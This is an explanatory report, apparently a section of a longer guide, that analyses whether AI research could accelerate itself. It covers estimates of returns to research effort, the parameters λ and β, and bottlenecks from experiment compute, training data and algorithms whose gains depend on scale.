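A λ of 1.40 may be too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6, although people working in parallel usually get in each other's way. In some models, λ cannot exceed 1. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months, only about six months longer than with a λ of 1.40.

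### The jump when automation arrives

The worked example starts at today's pace of progress, so it leaves out any one-off jump in that pace when AI takes over the research. But Chan and colleagues expect the automated workforce to be far larger than the human one.

In the equation, multiplying the workforce by ten multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes four times as fast and the first doubling takes a little over a month. With λ at 1.40, progress becomes 25 times as fast, the first doubling takes between five and six days, and the next tenfold speed-up takes about three weeks instead of 17 months. Forethought makes a more modest rough guess that software that doubled every six months before full automation would double every month or two after it. If the worked example started from a doubling time of 1.5 months, all its times would be a third as long, and the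 tenfold speed-up would take less than six months.

Results like the five-day doubling probably apply the equation outside the range where it works. Economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, and Chan and colleagues point out that it breaks down for extremely large workforces. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly, but researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware speed is limited. The jump would still happen if AI labour is useful and plentiful, but the equation is a poor guide to its size.

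### What a single measure leaves out

Replacing L with K × A assumes that doubling A has the same effect as doubling the research staff. This is straightforward when A measures inference efficiency, because doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many copies of a system. The assumption is less clearly justified when A measures training efficiency, which lets a company train a more capable system on the same chips. Chan and colleagues still assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to A in this case, but call the assumption "potentially questionable".

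Treating research labour as a single quantity assumes that enough weak researchers can match an excellent one, which may be false. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. If the assumption is false, running more copies of a mediocre AI is also a poor substitute for a better one, and gains in capability are worth more than the single measure implies.

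Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. More work on one task only partly makes up for less work on another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one can replace another, is 0.61, and any value below 1 means that the scarcest work eventually limits total research output.

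Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and AI can do half of the research tasks. Even with unlimited chips, the laboratory's output could rise only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI can instead do every task, but the chips can supply only as much labour as another 1,000 people, total output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both the share of tasks AI can do and the labour the chips can supply to grow fast enough, and neither can make up for a lack of the other.

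The model has two values of r instead of one. One is the efficiency return, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

The capability return is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, and assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. Judging by the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better algorithms. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the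 threshold.

Both estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the runs. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37 per cent, only the capability return in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Considering efficiency alone would have given self-sustaining acceleration in 56 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, and it also includes very gentle accelerations. In the worked example, with r at 1.07 and λ at 1, progress would take more than seven years to become ten times as fast, and efficiency would have to rise by a factor of more than a thousand trillion.

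When the two kinds of progress are separated, acceleration can also sustain itself without full automation, as long as the share of tasks that need humans shrinks fast enough. The most useful thing to measure is how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. That rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

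The new model only partly solves the problem of the weak researchers. Within each task, it still treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so many cheap attempts can equal one excellent attempt. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would treat this only as a gain in efficiency, so it may understate what better judgement adds. Leaving out experiment compute could also make an explosion look more likely than it is. And because some tasks in the model always need humans, it cannot describe what happens after full automation, for which the single-measure equation remains the simpler tool.

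### Common modelling errors

These mistakes can make a forecast wrong even when its arithmetic is right:

- Treating fast progress as proof that the feedback loop sustains itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how strongly better AI raises research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains build on each other if the first effect is stronger. In Burtsev's basic model, a bigger research budget speeds up progress without changing this balance. In the worked example, twice as many chips would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but each doubling would still take 76 per cent as long as the last. A forecast that relies only on a steep benchmark curve has probably made this mistake.

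- Assuming that λ and β never change. If r fell below 1 after five doublings in the worked example, progress would peak after about 14 months at nearly four times its starting pace, and never become ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a "growth spurt" could happen. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part becomes almost free, overall efficiency only doubles. A careful forecast says how much improvement it assumes is still possible, and in which parts of the work.

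- Assuming that better algorithms help equally at every scale. The usual formula for effective compute depends on this assumption, but some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to the level of training compute. If both start at 100 units, raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. The warning sign is an estimate of A from years when compute was growing quickly, applied to a future in which it is fixed.

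- Applying the threshold of 1 to the wrong measure. It is valid only if doubling A is worth doubling the research staff. Time horizons that double every 131 days grow about sevenfold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which would give an "r" of about 2.2. That number has no bearing on whether acceleration sustains itself unless a model with twice the horizon does the work of twice as many researchers. Similarly, published estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, although inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. It helps to check what A stands for in the data and whether it means the same thing in the equation.

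- Looking at one company in isolation. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can have self-sustaining acceleration even if none of them would have it alone. Suppose that, after allowing for rising difficulty, each unit of improvement at either of two similar laboratories leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 at the other. Neither reaches 1 by itself, but together they reach 1.1. A forecast for one company should say how much it learns from its rivals.

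- Measuring the return on all inputs and then increasing only one. Some studies measure research by total spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if only labour grows, as it would in a software intelligence explosion. If a study's measure of research effort includes chips, its r is too high for a forecast in which the number of chips stays the same.

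## Estimate the returns to research effort

Progress in AI can accelerate by itself only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Nobody can yet measure r in research that AI does alone, so researchers estimate it from history by comparing how fast a field has improved with how fast its research effort has grown. Most estimates for AI are above 1, but they are very uncertain and probably overstate what extra researchers could achieve without extra compute.

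### Two growth rates and their ratio

Suppose a field's efficiency rises sixteenfold in ten years at a steady rate, while its research staff grows eightfold. Efficiency has doubled four times and the staff three times, so r is 4/3, or about 1.33.

This works because two effects in the growth equation cancel out when growth is steady. The larger staff multiplies the growth rate by 8^λ, and the higher efficiency divides it by 16^β. Therefore 8^λ = 16^β, which gives 3λ = 4β and λ/β = 4/3.

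The ratio doesn't determine λ or β separately. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.75 fit the example, but so do 0.5 and 0.375. The ratio is also misleading if growth isn't steady. If the field's progress was slowing during those ten years, the staff was too small to sustain the average pace, and the true r is below 1.33. If progress was speeding up, the true r is higher.

### Chips, crops and the whole economy

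The best-known data on research effort come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers. For most fields, they estimate the number of researchers as the number that research spending could have hired at graduates' wages. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

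The American economy shows the same pattern. According to a 2017 draft of the paper, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. It had also fallen in research on crop yields, cancer and heart disease, and at more than 85 per cent of the companies in the sample.

Ideas can get much harder to find even when r is high. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5 for chips. For the American economy, r is about 0.3, because research effort grew much faster than productivity.

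The paper's online appendix (2019) gives values of β for many fields, and if λ is 1, r is 1/β. Moore's law has a β of 0.2, so r is again 5. American agriculture as a whole has a β of 1.6, so r is about 0.6. On one measure of research into corn yields, β is 6.4 and r is 0.16. Research productivity generally declined, but for cotton it rose on one of the two measures.

These estimates are uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the data for the American economy and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But research effort and productivity had both grown so smoothly that 66 years of data gave only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. The low r for the economy therefore depends on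 assuming that research drives growth, which is plausible but not shown by these data.

The value of r varies from well below 1 to about 5, so we cannot tell whether AI research would accelerate from the general observation that ideas get harder to find. We need data from AI, or at least from software.

### Chess programs and other software

The best software data that Erdil and colleagues found were for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They counted a gain of about 100 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, and measured research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of daily tests by 23 per cent a year. The simple ratio of these growth rates gives an r of 2.4.

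They then fitted the growth equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to use a neural network. This gave an r of 0.83, about a third of the simple ratio, though the margin of error includes 1. With the fitted values of λ and β, the growth in testing could sustain efficiency gains of only about 19 per cent a year. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so the equation implies that its progress would slow. Using the simple ratio means mistaking this temporary phase for steady growth.

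Erdil and colleagues had much less information about four other fields: computer vision (recognizing images), reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that look for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula), and linear programming (finding the best way to allocate limited resources). For each field, they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published papers on it.

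| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Simple ratio | Estimated r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

To get these estimates, they began with a very wide range for r, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it according to how well each value explained the average rate of improvement. A single observation narrowed the range a great deal, but it isn't enough to test whether the growth equation is right for the field. Some of the observations are rough. For example, the doubling time for SAT solvers combines the two-year doubling of Moore's law with another paper's statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

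Computer chess, the field with the best data, has an r below 1, while the four fields with central estimates above 1 have one data point each. The true r for AI could still be above 1, because chess programs may be harder to improve. But the simple ratio was almost three times too high in the one case where it could be checked against detailed software data.

### Estimates for AI research

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research input by the number of published papers. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues, who took the worked example's starting values from these estimates, also report 90 per cent credible intervals, which have a 90 per cent probability of containing r if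 the model is right. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would slow down.

Even within the interval for language models, different values of r lead to very different outcomes. If λ is 1, progress in the worked example takes 11 months to become ten times as fast when r is 3.21, and seven years or more when r is 1.07.

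Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, which uses OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the training efficiency of language models threefold. To combine the two inputs, they assumed that a company's spending on each reflects its contribution to research. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, and including their stock and a wider range of research costs, raises it to about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill used 67 per cent. With those weights, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96.

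Measuring research effort by papers instead of company inputs can therefore move r across the threshold. Neither measure is clearly better, because paper counts don't directly account for compute and OpenAI's inputs leave out what it learns from researchers elsewhere.

Forethought had reached a higher range a few months earlier. It starts from the estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision and makes two upward adjustments. Better training methods, improvements made after training and ways of running models faster might together raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. Applying both adjustments in full would give 5.6, but Forethought's best guess is roughly 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of chips.

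Forethought also checked its range against algorithms outside AI. Their median efficiency grew by 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, which suggests an r of about 4. Forethought warns against relying on this figure. Nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved, so the median could easily have been close to zero.

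### Errors that push the estimates up or down

The most serious problem is that AI companies were buying more chips while they were hiring more researchers, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to people must have come from the extra experiments those chips allowed. With OpenAI's figures, r would be about 1.29 if staff were the only input. But if compute accounts for two-thirds of the return on research, adding people without chips brings only a third of the full return of 0.96, and r falls to about 0.32.

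For the case where compute is fixed, Ho and Whitfill make the same cut to all their estimates, and all the central values fall below 1. In the worked example, r would drop from 1.39 to 0.46, and each doubling would take almost 50% longer than the one before. The true r could be even lower, because some algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, and researchers may find fewer of them once the runs stop growing.

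A cut of two-thirds may be too large or too small. It assumes that labour can partly make up for a lack of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get conflicting answers on whether it can from two models of the same four companies. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed number of chips might still be able to run more experiments every year. This is one reason Forethought only halves its range.

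Counting authors or papers can distort r in either direction. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of papers on language would miss. Such omissions distort r only if the number of missing researchers grew at a different rate from the number counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies, so counting only company research makes r too low. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months, r is 1.33 using a company-only count that doubles every 12 months, but 2 using a broader count that doubles every 18 months. But academic ideas may be less useful to companies that train much larger models, in which case leaving them out distorts r less.

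The quality of researchers may also change. When a field booms, many newcomers are less experienced than the people already there, so a headcount overstates the growth in useful effort and makes the estimate of r too low. The reverse could happen if a field starts to attract unusually talented people.

Most estimates leave out gains from post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into a useful assistant or a better problem-solver. They also leave out improvements in the tools and instructions around a model. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of these kinds often improved performance on particular tasks by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Including these gains would raise r, but by less than their size suggests, because the people who work on post-training would also have to count as research input, and their numbers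 have probably grown quickly. If most of the gain came from a few large early discoveries, it is also a poor guide to future growth.

Using training efficiency instead of inference efficiency may also make r too low. Forethought cites estimates that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months, while the cost of running an equally good model halved every 3.6 months. With the same growth in researchers, the second figure would give an r more than twice as high. But prices also fell because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown how similar r is for the two kinds of efficiency.

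Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that AI software improved at a constant pace, although they suspect that reasoning models sped it up. Their estimates are too low if progress was accelerating, and too high if it was slowing, as the fitted values imply for Stockfish. Progress may also have caused some of the growth in researchers, because companies and students are drawn to fields that already look promising. The apparent effect of that growth on progress would then be wrong.

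Adjusting for the largest of these errors gives a rough range for r. The full cut for fixed compute lowers the worked example's r from 1.39 to 0.46. Doubling r twice for the missing gains and then making the same cut gives 1.85. These limits are close to Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2, and the threshold of 1 is well inside that range. If λ is 1, an r of 2 makes progress ten times as fast in 14 months, while an r of 0.5 makes each doubling take twice as long as the last. A forecast that uses a single value, whether 1.4 or 0.5, therefore implies much more certainty than the evidence allows.

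### Why a λ above 1 is suspicious

The λ of 1.40 in the worked example would mean that researchers working in parallel help each other more than they get in each other's way. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that instead found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort.

The high λ probably comes from the method, although a larger group could in principle achieve more per person by letting its members specialise. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so the separate values depend heavily on the analysts' starting assumptions. Erdil and colleagues began with the same wide range for both parameters, with a median of 1 and no upper limit. If the data imply that λ is larger than β, the method can easily produce a λ above 1. For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02,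 which is consistent with almost any theory.

Growing compute may add to the problem. If the number of chips grows along with the number of researchers, the researchers can appear to more than double the rate of discovery even though much of the gain comes from the chips.

Erdil and colleagues could estimate λ and β separately for Stockfish, because its testing and efficiency grew unevenly enough. They found a λ of 0.39. If AI research had the same λ but kept an r of 1.39, progress in the worked example would take more than four and a half years to become ten times as fast, and efficiency would have to rise more than a billionfold. The 0.39 is not a good estimate for AI, because tests of a chess program are a very different input from AI researchers, but it comes mainly from data, unlike the 1.40.

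Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic, but hope that r is still roughly right, since the data determine this ratio better than they determine λ or β separately. Forecasts are safer if they take r from the estimates, try values of λ up to 1, and calculate β from r and λ. Using the published λ and β overstates any acceleration.

### Experiments that could settle the value

More historical data of the same kind would not remove most of these problems, because compute and researchers would still have grown together. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. A company could randomly assign researchers to different compute budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. Because the assignment is random, any consistent difference between the groups would be due to compute.

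Randomising labour as well would allow researchers to estimate λ and β separately. Suppose a team of AI researchers improves the efficiency of a training method by 10 per cent in a month. If a team twice the size, with the same compute, improves it by 15 per cent, λ is about 0.58. To measure β, the company could give another team of the original size a version that is already twice as efficient. If that team improves it by only 7 per cent, β is about 0.51, and r is about 1.14. Such tests are more practical with AI researchers than with people, because a company can run many identical teams.

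The results could still be misleading. A model asked to improve an old algorithm may already know the later discoveries from its training data, which would make the early steps look easier than they were. Methods that work in small experiments may also fail in the largest training runs. Ho and Whitfill therefore suggest testing how well new algorithms work at larger scales, but only a few companies have enough compute to run such tests at the scale of the most advanced models.

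Ho and Whitfill also want to find out how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data to separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithms. If better data explained most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI might also learn to produce better data.

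One reader of their article on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. They suggested studying why AI can't do particular research tasks, for example because it needs large amounts of data or has difficulty learning on the job. Such studies would help predict when full automation might arrive, but would not show whether progress accelerates afterwards.

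It is unclear whether anyone has run randomised experiments of this kind by late 2026, though AI companies could have done so privately. Chan and colleagues still base their 2026 calculation on Ho and Whitfill's historical estimates. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report the data needed for better estimates, including how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

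## Check for shortages of compute, data and human judgement

The worked example assumes that research needs only an AI workforce. Real AI research also needs chips for experiments, data for training and, for now, people to make the decisions that AI makes badly. If any of these stays scarce, it limits how much even an unlimited AI workforce can speed up research.

### How a scarce input caps research

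Researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips by planning each experiment more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute in this way. Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs. With equal weights for experiment compute, K, and research labour, L, it is:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, so research output (R) is also 1. Compute then stays at 1 while labour grows. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L rises. Eventually only the compute term matters, and R approaches a cap of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

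At σ = 0.5, infinite labour only doubles research output, and at σ = 0.8 it multiplies output by 16. Output has no upper limit if σ is 1 or more, but at exactly 1 it rises only with the square root of labour.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
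| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No cap |

The value of σ makes little difference to a company that hires ten times as many people, but a large difference to one that suddenly has a thousand times as many AI researchers. The cap also depends on the weights. If compute's weight is two-thirds, the figure Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, the cap at σ = 0.8 falls from 16 to about 5.

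With λ at 1 and r at 1.39, progress in the worked example becomes ten times as fast in 23 months if labour is the only input. If experiment compute has half the weight and stays fixed, progress slows instead, because a 1 per cent gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce by 1 per cent, which at first adds only 0.5 per cent to research output, while ideas become about 0.7 per cent harder to find. At σ = 0.8, nine doublings of efficiency take almost 12 years instead of 21 months.

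Full automation could still bring a burst of progress by suddenly enlarging the workforce. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold overnight and σ were 0.8, progress would at first be eight times as fast, and efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in nine months. By then, ideas would be so much harder to find that progress would have fallen back to its original pace. The real burst might be smaller, because AI researchers run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

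### Two estimates of σ and why they disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. They assume that a company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and chips that produces a given amount of research. If a company uses 2 per cent more compute per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, σ is 2.

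The inputs in the first model are employees and raw computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of spending fell. Companies do this when one input can easily replace the other, so the estimate of σ is high, at 2.58.

The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than computing became cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that extra researchers could not make up for missing experiments. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing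 without extra experiments.

The two models differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Suppose a company tests its ideas on runs a thousandth the size of its biggest one. If that fraction has to stay the same, each test needs ten times as much compute when the biggest run grows tenfold. If tests of a fixed size remain informative, they get cheaper as computing does. As long as the fraction stays constant, its size doesn't affect σ.

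The two estimates give very different results in the worked example. With equal weights and a σ of 2.58, progress slows slightly for a little over two doublings, then accelerates as labour replaces compute. With a σ of zero, each doubling takes about 65 per cent longer than the last, and nine doublings take about 50 years.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In the first estimate, σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That value does imply a cap, but with equal weights the cap is more than 300-fold.

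The one-third assumption is rough, since Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development, including what it called "training" as well as "research". Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run for each released model, assuming for GPT-4.5 that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for three to five and a half months. These costs totalled only about $500 million, so most of the "training" budget must have paid for something else. The error would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

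Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to publish their spending before going public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest covers synthetic data and models that the companies never released, as well as experiments.

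Companies clearly value experiments enough to spend heavily on them. The figures also show that a company short of experiment compute can't get much more by giving up final training runs. If OpenAI had cancelled all its final runs in 2024, it would have had only about a tenth more compute for everything else. More could come from reducing waste. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. AI researchers working around the clock could cut some of that lost time.

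### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that σ is probably higher in AI research than in most of the economy. Estimates for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. A typical value for American manufacturing, 0.7, would cap AI research output at about five times its present level. Forethought thinks any cap below tenfold is implausible, and that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which would put the cap at 32-fold or higher. It bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of ways abundant labour could help, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the code. Forethought's range is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the manufacturing estimates are also a weak guide, because they come from cases in which the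 ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold.

Researchers could save compute by learning more from small runs. They already train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and predict how a large one will perform. If AI found a way to make equally good predictions from runs a tenth the size, the same chips could test ten times as many ideas. This would relieve the shortage even in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because experiments would no longer need to be a constant fraction of the size of the largest run.

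Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they don't always let a company run more experiments. If the company uses the efficiency gain to train a more capable model, and its experiments have to scale up with that model, it can run only as many as before.

Forethought doubts that experiments have to keep up with the size of the largest training runs. Over the past ten years, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good but not conclusive evidence against a σ of zero. If much of the measured progress came from using the same algorithms in larger runs, it could have continued even while a shortage of experiments was slowing the discovery of new algorithms.

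Some improvements need few or no large experiments. Better scaffolding can make an existing model more useful, and theoretical work can rule out an idea before anyone tests it. A company with a large workforce and a fixed number of chips can choose research that suits that combination. The workforce could become more skilled as well as larger, which estimates of σ from other industries don't cover. Forethought reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times.

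Skill in choosing experiments can replace compute only up to a point. If one test in 20 leads to an improvement, perfect choices would raise the number of improvements twentyfold. After that, the company needs more tests, or tests that use less compute.

Taking all this into account, Forethought puts the chance of a very large software explosion, which it defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year with no new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

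### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Compute could also limit progress after researchers find a better algorithm, if the algorithm brings large gains only in large training runs. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, thinks a crux of the whole debate is whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform as well. Together, the innovations they tested made small models only about eight times as efficient. This is less than the product of the separate gains, which is almost 22 times, because some of the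 innovations overlap. Even after including published estimates for several other innovations, the total gain was less than 100 times.

Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The first was the switch to the Transformer from an older type of neural network called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extended to the training runs of 2023, this trend implies a 352-fold gain. The second change was to increase training data in step with model size, whereas developers had previously put more of their extra compute into larger models. This gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

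Efficiency can therefore appear to rise when nobody has discovered anything new. Suppose an algorithm saves a factor of 10 in a small training run, 20 in a run ten times larger and 40 in one a hundred times larger. A company that keeps enlarging its runs will record steady progress from this one algorithm, but if it stops at the middle size, the saving will stay at a factor of 20.

The measured rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider "mixture-of-experts" Transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, trained with more compute every year. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero. Estimates of r that use such growth rates may count growth in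 compute as a return on research.

If training compute stops growing, this source of progress stops too. Gundlach and colleagues add that new algorithms of this kind would also be harder to find, because they look unimpressive in small tests. In a later article, Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with fixed training compute, which would halve r. In the worked example, r would fall from 1.39 to 0.70, and if λ is 1, each doubling would take 36 per cent longer than the last. A shortage of experiments would slow progress further.

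The effect may be weaker than these results suggest. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by current standards. In a February 2026 article, Epoch AI objects that the results for the largest runs come from extending a trend across five orders of magnitude. It also notes that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's results, and they don't cover the reasoning models that appeared after 2023.

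Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers had little incentive to look for anything else. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that work well at the existing scale, though nobody knows how many exist.

Compute is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But annual global investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion, and Epoch AI argues that building chips and data centres even faster would require dramatic economic changes. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

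### Data and answers that computers can check

Language models learn mainly from text that people have written. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. This matters less for a software intelligence explosion than for continued growth in model size. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that better software reaches the same ability with less data as well as less compute, and that researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

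The quality of data may matter more than the quantity. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that much of what forecasters attribute to better algorithms comes from better training data. His main example is that two openly available models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3, have almost identical designs, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this to a larger dataset with many more examples of the skills that benchmarks test. Companies pay for such examples, and two of the main suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenues of around $1 billion.

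Millidge says he is relying on experience in the field and has no detailed evidence. He suggests much the same test of old and new data as Ho and Whitfill. Epoch AI also thinks data explains a large part of the gains, and gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. But distillation requires a better model to learn from, so it helps followers catch up more than it helps the leader move ahead.

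If Millidge is right, the effect on recursive self-improvement depends on where better data comes from. Companies have improved their data partly by filtering out poor text. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to bring only a one-time gain, but they think AI could take over more of the work of producing data for later stages of training.

AI can already produce good training data when a computer can check the answers. A model attempts many mathematics problems, a program marks the attempts, and the correct solutions become training material. This works because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. For programming, companies build practice environments in which a model gets a reward if its code passes tests. Much of AI research suits this kind of training, because a program can measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to train.

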